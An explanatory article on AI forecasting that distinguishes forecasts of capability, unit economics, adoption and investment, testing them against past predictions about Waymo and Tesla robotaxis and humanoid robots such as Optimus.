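# Separating capability, adoption and investment when forecasting AI

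## Four things a forecast about AI can be about

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) states what AI systems will do, or what will happen because of them, by some date. Governments use such forecasts to time regulation, companies to decide what to build, and safety researchers to judge how long they have. The forecasts come from surveys, prediction markets, extrapolated trends and individual experts, and they differ widely. Some of the disagreement is about the future, but a good part of it arises because forecasters are predicting different quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of two forecasts that may both be right: a researcher expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most economically valuable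 work) by 2030, and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, operators build it into products and workflows, and society measurably changes. These stages mostly leave out money, so a forecaster also has to track what a single ride or task earns and costs, and how much investors commit to the whole enterprise.

### The variables and their units

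Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions and at a stated reliability. A car that can drive itself on a dry freeway at noon has a different capability from one that can drive in a snowstorm at night, and a program that fixes a software bug half the time differs from one that fixes it 99 times in 100. For language models, the best-known unit is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found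 that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Unit economics is the revenue and cost, in dollars, of one unit of service, such as a ride, a task or an hour of a robot's work. Companies rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it from accounts, prices and regulators' data. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has to report its operations to the California Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) analyzed the figures for the third quarter of 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In that quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier, and remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides. Empty miles wear out the car without earning a fare, and remote staff draw wages, so both figures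 belong in any estimate of what a ride costs, although neither is itself a cost in dollars.

Adoption is how many people or firms use a system, and for how much of their work. It depends on users' choices and is easy to confuse with deployment, which is a developer's or operator's decision to put the system into real service. The two moved in opposite directions at Waymo in the third quarter. The area that the company reported to the California regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, while its rides in the state fell 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million. (Hubbard reads the larger area as a statement of intent, since Waymo is opening it gradually.) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the service had reached 14 cities. That figure measures deployment, and readers could not infer from it what share of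 trips in those cities Waymo carried.

With software, the gap between access and use can be even wider, because a company can give hundreds of millions of people access overnight. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

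Surveys are the usual source of adoption figures, which depend heavily on the question asked. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Among people with jobs, 27% had used it for work at least once in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday. A forecaster could reasonably cite any of the three numbers as "adoption". Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) point out in *How do new technologies diffuse?* that a 50% adoption rate among firms is a poor guide to a technology's economic effect if most of those firms barely use it. Adoption also differs widely between the United States and Europe, and between European countries (Blandin, Deming and colleagues, 2026).

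Investment is the money that companies and investors commit to building AI, through funding rounds, capital spending and computing contracts. Forecasters measure it in dollars per year, using securities filings, annual reports and announcements. These records are better than those most forecasters of capability or adoption have, but the categories of investment overlap. A start-up may spend its funding round on a computing contract, which a cloud company then meets by building a data centre, so adding up all three counts the same money more than once.

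Impact is the effect on the world, such as growth, lost jobs, accidents and deaths. It results from the four variables rather than being one of them. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Impacts typically have many causes at once, so the timing alone does not establish that Waymo is responsible. Impact usually follows adoption, but Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely.

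### One sentence, four forecasts

"AI will replace human drivers by 2030" sounds like a single forecast. Here are four that it could mean, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Variable | Forecast for the end of 2030 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In any US city, and in any weather in which people normally drive, a car with no driver and no remote assistance completes 9,999 trips out of 10,000, with no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers have | Independent road tests and crash reports |
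| Unit economics | In the ten largest US ride-hailing markets, a driverless ride costs the operator less than the same ride with a paid driver, counting the vehicle, remote staff and empty miles | Operators' audited accounts |
| Adoption | Driverless cars carry more than half of all US ride-hailing trips | Trip counts from regulators and operators |
| Investment | Companies spend more on driverless vehicles in 2030 than they did in 2026 | Annual reports and funding announcements |

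Almost any combination of outcomes is possible. The adoption forecast could come true while the capability forecast fails, if operators stay in cities they know well, suspend service in bad weather and pay people to help stuck cars. A car could meet the capability test and still cost more to run than a driver's wage. It could be cheaper than a driver and still carry few people, because a state refuses permits or factories cannot build cars fast enough. Investment could rise even if the other three forecasts fail, or fall because the engineering is finished and companies need fewer researchers. A forecast that drivers will lose their jobs is separate from all four. It is a forecast of impact, and it could fail even if driverless cars carried most ride-hailing trips, because cheaper rides may lead people to take more of them and many drivers work in trucks and buses.

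The right-hand column sketches a resolution criterion for each forecast, meaning the rule and data source that settle whether it came true. Without one, people can still argue about whether a forecast came true after its date has passed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own 2018 forecasts every year, had to add a grade for events that appear to have happened but depended on human helpers whom the companies did not disclose (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 2026). A criterion that specifies whether remote assistance counts removes that doubt in advance.

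However, Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms have to narrow a broad idea such as AGI to make it precise enough to check, and that the narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those in expert surveys. Wording alone can also change a date by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

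A conditional forecast says what will happen if some other stated event happens. For example, "If driverless rides cost less than human-driven ones by 2028, driverless cars will carry half of ride-hailing trips by 2030." If driverless rides don't cost less by 2028, the forecast is void and should not be scored as right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey of economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters. The economists' unconditional forecast implies US growth of 2.5% a year to 2050. Their forecast for a world of very rapid AI progress implies 3.5% a year, but they gave that world only a 14% chance of being the closest match to 2030. Quoting the 3.5% without its condition misrepresents it as the growth they expect. Conditional forecasts can also help show why experts disagree. In the full paper of the same title, Karger,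 Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced most of the experts' differences to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to how soon it would arrive.

### Brooks's four time scales

The variables are harder to forecast together if they move at different speeds. Brooks (2026) argues in the 1 August essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that they do, and that people make badly wrong predictions because they jump from one time scale to another.

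According to Brooks, new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. He traces today's language models back to a mathematical model of the neuron from 1943, a version that became dominant in 1960, and the 2012 result that put neural networks ahead of older methods for labelling images. Hype grows much faster. Brooks recalls no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement on a bus was for agents. Deployment at scale, from a well-engineered product to mass use, takes twenty years or more even for software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Work on Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Hardware is slower. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich, and 39 years later he counts about 4,000 licensed Waymo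 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Reshaping an economy takes longest. Electrification, air travel and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale.

Brooks describes a gold rush just after a laboratory success, when major refinements of the same idea arrive every six months or so. That pace follows decades of slow work, and it doesn't indicate how long a taxi company needs to build and staff a fleet. But an observer who starts following the field during the gold rush can easily assume that factories, supply chains, customer support and business habits will change just as quickly.

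Brooks's scales only partly match the four variables. His research scale covers capability up to the laboratory demonstration, but systems keep improving in use. Hype is not one of the four variables, though it raises and lowers investment. His third scale combines deployment and adoption, and his fourth is impact. Unit economics has no scale, although in the scorecard Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit.

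The durations are also open to dispute. WIPO's economists measured the average lag between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in other countries, and found that it shrank from almost 50 years for the telegraph to about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. These lags are limited evidence against Brooks, because first use in a country is closer to deployment than to mass adoption. A study of 31 household appliances that WIPO cites is more relevant. It found that in the middle of the twentieth century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation in American homes, and that this time had roughly halved by the 1980s. However, a firm often has to reorganise to adopt AI, which a household doesn't have to do to use a microwave oven.

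A reader of the essay raised this objection, asking Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, and he replied that everyone makes the mistake of thinking this time is different. That is a fair warning about enthusiasm, but it does not address the data. Sarma and colleagues, who are more careful, accept that productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after its first adoption in US manufacturing. They warn against assuming the same gap for AI, since software spreads through the cloud and a sufficiently capable system might help to deploy itself. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about whether AI is spreading faster than older technologies. Brooks's ordering of the scales is better supported than his numbers of years.

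### Three recurring confusions

Many forecasting errors come from using evidence about one variable to predict when another will change, and three versions are common. One is to treat a demonstration as a finished product. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that it folded that shirt at least once, but not how often it fails, what an hour of its work costs or whether someone was nearby to help. For this reason, Brooks (2025) gave *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, a talk to an AI conference, the subtitle "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient".

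Investment reflects what investors believe about future capability and revenue, so spending is not proof of progress. Those beliefs can be wrong, even if, as Sarma and colleagues argue, people with their own money at stake make informed bets. The link between investment and capability is also hard to check. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record, found only sparse connections between data on the resources that went into AI systems and data on what those systems could do.

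The opposite mistake is to read slow uptake as proof that capability has stalled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if capabilities keep advancing fast. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 came round to their view, since one underwhelming release has no bearing on it. Claims about capability need their own evidence. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the skills AI systems need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

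## What went wrong in the self-driving forecasts

Self-driving cars are a good test of these distinctions because executives and analysts published forecasts about them, up to a decade ago, for specific dates that have now passed. Four of the best-known forecasts are below.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Variable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Business Insider's research arm | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Deployment | Depends on what counts as self-driving |
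| 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Adoption | Almost none in 2021 |
| March 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover | Up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, serving a potential million trips a day | Deployment and adoption | About 4,000 cars and a little over 71,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Deployment | None in 2020 |

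All of these forecasts (on the usual reading of the first) assume a forecast of capability, but none of them is itself a forecast of capability. The forecasters expected a car that could drive itself within a few years, and they assumed the fleet and the passengers would follow almost immediately.

The wording of two of the forecasts also makes them hard to score. Business Insider's analysts counted any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited help from the driver, which includes many ordinary cars with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. Most people who repeated the number thought it meant cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced "up to" 20,000 cars and a "potential" million trips, so falling short of those numbers would not, strictly speaking, prove the announcement wrong. A fair score would measure how close Waymo came to them.

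These four forecasts may not have been unusually bad. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. The executives were selling the technology, and Brooks did not choose the predictions at random, so his list is better evidence about company promises than about forecasters in general.

### The capability came roughly on time

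In October 2020, Waymo opened a ride service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. If Zimmer or Musk had forecast only that some company would be carrying paying passengers in driverless cars by 2021, he would have been right.

The cars also crash less than people do, as far as the evidence goes. Waymo's own researchers compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although the cars drove 18% more miles. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. This rate can't be compared with the usual human figures, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers don't report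 most scrapes.

Waymo's cars could drive themselves only under certain conditions, which the company has been relaxing one at a time. For years it kept to surface streets in warm, dry places. At the start of 2026, Brooks noted that Waymo had promised no date for any city with regular heavy snow. In September it began opening to riders in Denver, Compton reported, but that is little evidence of how the cars will perform there in January.

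Crash rates also miss some failures. In November 2025 a Waymo tried three times to pass a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a nine-foot load hung over the road. He stood in its path until it stopped trying, and he infers that a remote worker finally gave it directions. There was no collision, so the episode would not appear in the crash statistics.

### Rides and cars fell short by a factor of fourteen

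Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week in early November 2026. 500,000 trips a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day in the 2018 announcement.

A million trips a day from 20,000 cars means 50 trips per car per day. Waymo's cars now make about 18, and the fleet is a fifth of the size the announcement suggested. Together these explain the fourteenfold shortfall. A forecaster in 2018 could have questioned the figure of 50 without knowing anything about neural networks, because it means one trip every 29 minutes, day and night, with no time set aside for charging, cleaning or the hours when few people want a taxi.

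Waymo's ridership has still grown fast. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo first reached 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. If rides kept doubling every year, Waymo would reach a million rides a day around the start of 2030, about eight years later than the 2018 announcement implied.

Waymo's weekly trips don't seem to have kept doubling. In a February 2026 interview, the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described a path to a million trips a week during the year (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). In November the figure being quoted was still "more than 500,000". That figure may be out of date, but the California data also suggest slower growth. The state's September rate of 357,000 rides a week was a record, but only about 8% above the April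 peak. If California stayed at that level, the other states would have to supply more than 640,000 rides a week for Waymo to reach a million.

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) raised the possibility of a much higher total, about 4 million trips a month or 920,000 a week. California accounted for 1.53 million trips in September, so the rest of the country would have had to provide about 2.5 million. No other figure here supports that. Weekly trips will almost certainly fall short of the target of a million.

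DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, the same number Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover gave in 2018 with an earlier deadline. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Even with all 20,000 cars making 18 trips a day each, the total would be about 360,000 trips a day, still far below the daily figure forecast in 2018.

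### Money poured in and drained out

Investors put large sums into self-driving throughout this period, but their decisions were a poor guide to how well the technology worked. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not open with regulators about it. GM suspended the service, then shut the business down in December 2024. The closure was poor evidence about whether driverless taxis worked, since Waymo was providing 250,000 rides a week within a few months.

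Waymo has continued to raise money. In February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round that valued the company at $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that its parent, Alphabet, contributed $13 billion. Outside investors therefore supplied perhaps $3 billion, so the valuation is limited evidence of what they think Waymo is worth. In October, Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

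Revenue is small beside these sums. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo brought in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Neither figure is Waymo's alone, because the division includes other businesses, such as internet service. If the whole loss were Waymo's, it would be about $315 per ride. That is an upper limit on Waymo's loss, and it is almost no help in estimating unit economics, because most of the money may go to engineering and new cities rather than carrying passengers.

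### What a ride costs

The California filings allow a better estimate, at least of the part that depends on distance. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state were empty, so its cars drove 1 ÷ (1 − 0.479) = 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70 a quarter earlier. The average ride also grew from 3.93 miles to 4.25, so total driving per ride rose from about 6.7 miles to 8.2.

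The filings do not include the price of a car or the number of remote staff, so the dollar figures below are estimates based on round-number assumptions. A car with its sensors costs $150,000 and lasts 250,000 miles, or about five years at the roughly 50,000 miles a year that Waymo's cars seem to cover. That mileage comes from dividing the 50 million driverless miles a quarter in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) among 4,000 cars. Electricity, insurance, cleaning and repairs cost 50 cents a mile. A remote worker costs $40 an hour, spends five minutes on each stopped car and waits for calls three quarters of the time. Cars need this help 4.9 times per thousand miles, the rate in the filings for both quarters.

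| Estimated cost of a 4.25-mile ride | With 41.1% of miles empty | With 47.9% of miles empty |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Car | $4.33 | $4.89 |
| Electricity, insurance, cleaning, repairs | $3.61 | $4.08 |
| Remote assistance | $0.47 | $0.53 |
| Total | $8.41 | $9.50 |

The extra empty miles add about $1.10, or 13%, to a ride of the same length. Everything in the table rises together because remote help depends on the number of miles driven, not the number of rides given.

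Sacra estimates Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026, when it was giving about 400,000 rides a week, which is roughly $17 a ride. If this estimate and the cost estimate above are both near the truth, each ride leaves around $7.50 to pay for depots, customer service, engineers and the workers who go out to the cars. Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open.

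The estimated cost of a ride depends heavily on the price of the car. If Waymo can cut that price to $75,000, a ride costs about $2.45 less, more than twice what the extra empty miles added. The cost of remote staff matters much less. California's 161,824 assisted stops in the quarter come to about 73 an hour. At five minutes each, they would keep six people busy on average, with around 25 on shift, so covering the whole week would take perhaps a hundred employees. Tripling the cost of remote staff would add about a dollar to each ride.

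On these assumptions, the price of the car and the share of empty miles matter more to profit than the rate of human intervention, which Brooks treats as decisive. But assisted stops may be only part of the help the cars get. Brooks wrote in January that the cars were believed to call on a person every few miles, whereas the filings show one assisted stop every 206 miles. Both could be right if most requests are quick questions that don't count as stops. If a car asked something every three miles and each answer took half a minute, remote staff would cost about $3.60 a ride, enough to make Brooks's view plausible.

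Hubbard offers several possible reasons for the jump in empty miles. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained riders, sent cars to prepare new territory, or distributed them poorly while its freeway routes were only partly open. If so, some of the increase is temporary. But Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet in fourteen months, so it is likely to add cars faster than demand grows again.

### Two occasions when the service shrank

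On 20 December 2025 a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person before it crosses. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Brooks, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived so fast that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers blocked traffic at intersections. Waymo then suspended its service in the area and had the cars pull over.

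The cars would have scored the same in a road test on 19 December as in one a week earlier. The service failed because too few people were available to answer the cars' requests for help. It was also a capability failure if the test forbids remote help, since a car that never needed to ask would have kept moving. But nearly every published measure of robotaxi performance comes from cars that have help on call, so it describes the cars and their staff together, on a day when the staff can keep up. Average demand for help determines the wage bill, but continuity of service depends on demand in the worst hour. A forecaster who wants to know whether the cars will run after an earthquake therefore needs to know how many people Waymo can put on shift and whether the phone network will be working.

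Waymo responded by updating the software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross intersections more decisively. Brooks interprets this as the company removing a safety check because it could not staff it. Waymo says it introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was small. Both accounts could be true, and either way the number of staff changed how the cars drive.

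In spring 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways altogether for more than two months, then gradually restored access from the end of July. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard says only that the drop coincided with the pause. Nobody has shown how many riders the freeways account for, and summer demand may have been weak anyway. But the cars' record on city streets was as good in August as in May, so a forecast of rides based on that record would have missed the drop.

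Extrapolating an adoption curve does not account for service interruptions. A forecaster can allow for them crudely by counting how often an operator has suspended some or all of its service in the past few years. American examples include Cruise's shutdown, the San Francisco power cut and the freeway pause, so roughly one serious interruption a year is a reasonable starting guess.

### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

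Brooks made his forecasts in January 2018 to counter the executives' forecasts, and he predicted the speed of rollout far better than they did. But he was too pessimistic about capability. He wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, would not arrive before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early.

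However, he graded the forecast "hemming and hawing" rather than wrong. He uses that grade for services that rely on undisclosed human help. He had already refused to count Cruise's service in 2023 because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time, and he assumed the same of Waymo unless Waymo clearly denied it.

One objection is that Brooks changed the definition after the fact, in his own favour. His 2018 forecast does not mention remote staff. The note beside it describes the target as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do, and a passenger in San Francisco would say that Waymo does it. Remote help is also compatible with the usual technical standard, the levels of driving automation set by the engineering body SAE International. SAE distinguishes advising a car from driving it remotely. A car that receives advice can still be at level 4, meaning that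 it needs no human driver within its permitted area and conditions.

Brooks defends his 2032 forecast by arguing that everyone in 2018 understood self-driving to mean no further human input, and that the whole economic promise depended on this. He has a point about the promise, because investors were told that a robotaxi would eliminate the driver's wage, and a service that replaces the driver with a remote team, roadside helpers and cleaners saves only part of it. But that is an argument about unit economics, and Brooks uses it to score a forecast about capability, adding a condition after the result was known. It would have been better to mark the 2032 forecast as too pessimistic and write a new one about the cost of human help per ride.

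The word "undisclosed" is also less accurate than it was. Operators in California now report how often remote staff help a stopped car, so outsiders can track the number each quarter.

Brooks's remaining city forecast, made in 2018, was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. At the start of 2026 Waymo was in five cities, and Brooks expected it to reach ten by the end of the year. According to Hong, it was in 15 by the end of October, with 15 more on its list. Brooks will probably still be right about 2028, but by a smaller margin than he expected in January.

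### Tesla

Musk has forecast driverless Teslas more often than anyone, and after 2019 he kept changing the quantity he forecast. His forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was about deployment. In July 2025, a month after Tesla started a small pilot in Austin, he forecast deployment in different units, saying the service would be available to half the US population by the end of that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). In October he spoke of 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. By November he was speaking of doubling the fleet, which Brooks estimates would have meant 60 cars. Musk also named six more cities for 2025, but Tesla was not running robotaxis in any of them at the end of the year.

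Tesla's first rides had an employee in the front passenger seat, so for months there was no driverless service to measure. By July 2026 paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without an employee in the car. Waymo had passed 220 million driverless miles by the end of March. Tesla executives had promoted their software as a solution that would work anywhere, in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city method, but they later explained to analysts that regulations differ from city to city.

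Tesla's service then grew faster. 刘's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis were operating in eight cities in Texas and Florida by early December 2026. Those in Austin and Dallas include Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) gives Tesla's total as 10 million driverless miles, with no injuries or airbag deployments between 22 January and 18 October. The July figure covered paid rides only, so the two totals may not be comparable, and Waymo's fleet drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. Even so, Tesla's growth counts against Brooks as well as Musk. In January Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that a car without controls was years from any realistic deployment, but Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin in September.

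On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). This forecast covers only capability, and Musk gave no test for "work", so he could still say he had been right even if Tesla fell short on permits, cost and the number of cars. His record on permits is poor. In January he expected approval of the supervised version in Europe and China by February. Nine EU countries had approved it by the third quarter, and in December he was still hoping for China and the rest of the EU by the end of the month.

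A few minutes after the 99% forecast, a shareholder asked about buying a Cybercab, and Musk was much more cautious. He said Tesla was "a little bit slow" to sell them because they have no controls. The cars run only inside mapped areas, so an owner who wanted to go further would be stuck. He expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the fleet and spread the burden of cleaning, damage and rescues across it. This answer is more useful to a forecaster than the 99% forecast because it concerns what Tesla will deploy in 2027 and who will pay for it.

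## What went wrong in the forecasts about humanoid robots

At the same shareholder meeting, Musk said he expects a useful version of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). A humanoid robot has roughly a person's shape, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and companies build them because homes and workplaces already suit that shape. Musk has been giving dates for Optimus since 2021, and nearly all of them have slipped. Some analysts made the opposite mistake. They were right to doubt the robots but wrong about investment in them.

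### What a useful humanoid needs

Brooks, who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, listed in January what the current ones lack. Their grasp is usually a slow pinch, whereas a person can pick out an object by touch without seeing it, or hold several small things in one hand while moving one of them. Their batteries last minutes rather than hours, and they can't recharge themselves. When they fall, someone has to help them up. (This last item is the least secure, since some smaller humanoids have stood up unaided in their makers' videos.)

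Safety is harder because a walking robot stays upright only while its motors run. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall on the person who presses it. Brooks estimates that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, so halving the weight cuts the danger to about an eighth. Many developers are now making lighter robots, but a light robot can't carry much or steady an elderly person getting out of bed. Elderly care is one of the main arguments for the human shape.

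A video can hide a robot's reliance on a human operator. In early 2024 Musk posted one of Optimus folding laundry, and viewers spotted that a person just outside the frame was controlling it (Morris (2024), *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*). Such a video shows that the robot's arms and hands can make the movements, but the operator supplies the perception and judgment. This remote operation takes more labor than the remote assistance that Waymo's cars get, because one person can advise many cars but can move the arms of only one robot at a time.

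Scripted routines also mislead because the robot may fail as soon as someone moves the shirt. Musk made this complaint about rival companies' demonstrations in October 2026. Brooks notes that companies' videos show robots handling objects on their own, but that a person is operating the robot in every live demonstration of object handling. A company can film twenty attempts and publish the best one, which it can't do in front of an audience.

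### Tesla's targets

The targets below come from Morris in Fortune (2022), Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) and Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

| Stated | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2022 | On sale as early as 2023 | Still not on sale |
| April 2024 | Working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Tesla said two robots were doing factory tasks; no outside deliveries |
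| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | Hundreds at most in 2025; no outside deliveries in 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, several thousand doing useful things by the end of the year | Hundreds at most, none in material use |
| January 2026 | Production starts before the end of 2026 | Met |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

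Tesla has not published how many Optimus robots it made in 2025. Verdict cited a report that it made hundreds, when the goal had already fallen to 5,000, and Electrek saw no evidence of even hundreds. In January 2026 Musk told investors that the robots were not in use in Tesla's factories "in a material way". New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* checked 11 of Musk's promises about Optimus and found that he had clearly kept only one, to show a working prototype in 2022.

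Tesla met a target this year for building Optimus robots. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, reports that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do preprogrammed tasks in supervised areas, and the model now in production isn't the one Tesla plans to sell. A forecast of robots built can therefore come true without the robots doing any useful work. Tesla's third-quarter accounts don't help outsiders judge how much useful work the robots do, because they give no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, as 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

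Tesla's date for outside deliveries has slipped about as fast as time has passed. Over the 30 months from April 2024, it moved from some time in 2025 to the end of 2027, a delay of two to three years. The announced date is therefore of little use to a forecaster, though it would be too harsh to extrapolate and conclude that Tesla will never deliver a robot. Tracking which obstacles Tesla has overcome is more useful. It now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024, but Musk said in October that the robot's hands, durability and AI all still needed work. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and the robot as a whole must not wear out after a month.

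Outsiders predicted much of what went wrong. In 2025, Musk promised 500,000 robots in 2027. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor whose former team members work on Optimus, praised how it walked and handled objects but told The Independent that the timeline was too optimistic.

### A robot in one American home in ten

The head of a humanoid company made the boldest of the adoption forecasts, that humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks cites it as an example of hype and says that no technology has ever spread so fast. Even without settling that historical claim, we can test the forecast by calculating how many robots it requires.

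The United States has about 133 million households, so the forecast implies about 13 million robots. If sales to homes start from almost nothing at the beginning of 2027 and the deadline is the end of 2030, companies would have to deliver an average of 3.3 million a year. Bank of America expected 90,000 humanoids to ship worldwide in 2026, for all purposes, according to Fortune (2026). That is itself a forecast, made in the spring, but the required average is 37 times higher, so a large error would not close the gap. Even if every robot went to an American home, shipments would have to more than triple every year from 90,000 and reach about nine million in 2030.

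Bank of America forecasts that 1.2 million humanoid robots will ship in 2030. If shipments grow steadily to that level, about 2.4 million will ship worldwide from 2026 through 2030, enough for fewer than 2% of American households. Tesla's Fremont line is designed to build a million robots a year, so even three full years at that rate would supply less than a quarter of the total needed.

The supply of parts also limits production. A million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears in the joints. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*, estimates that this is six times current world output. Today's gear factories could supply about 170,000 of the robots a year if they sold to nobody else, and 3.3 million robots a year would take twenty times their output. Factories can expand, and Musk told shareholders that Tesla is inventing new ways to make the gears, but he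 named no suppliers.

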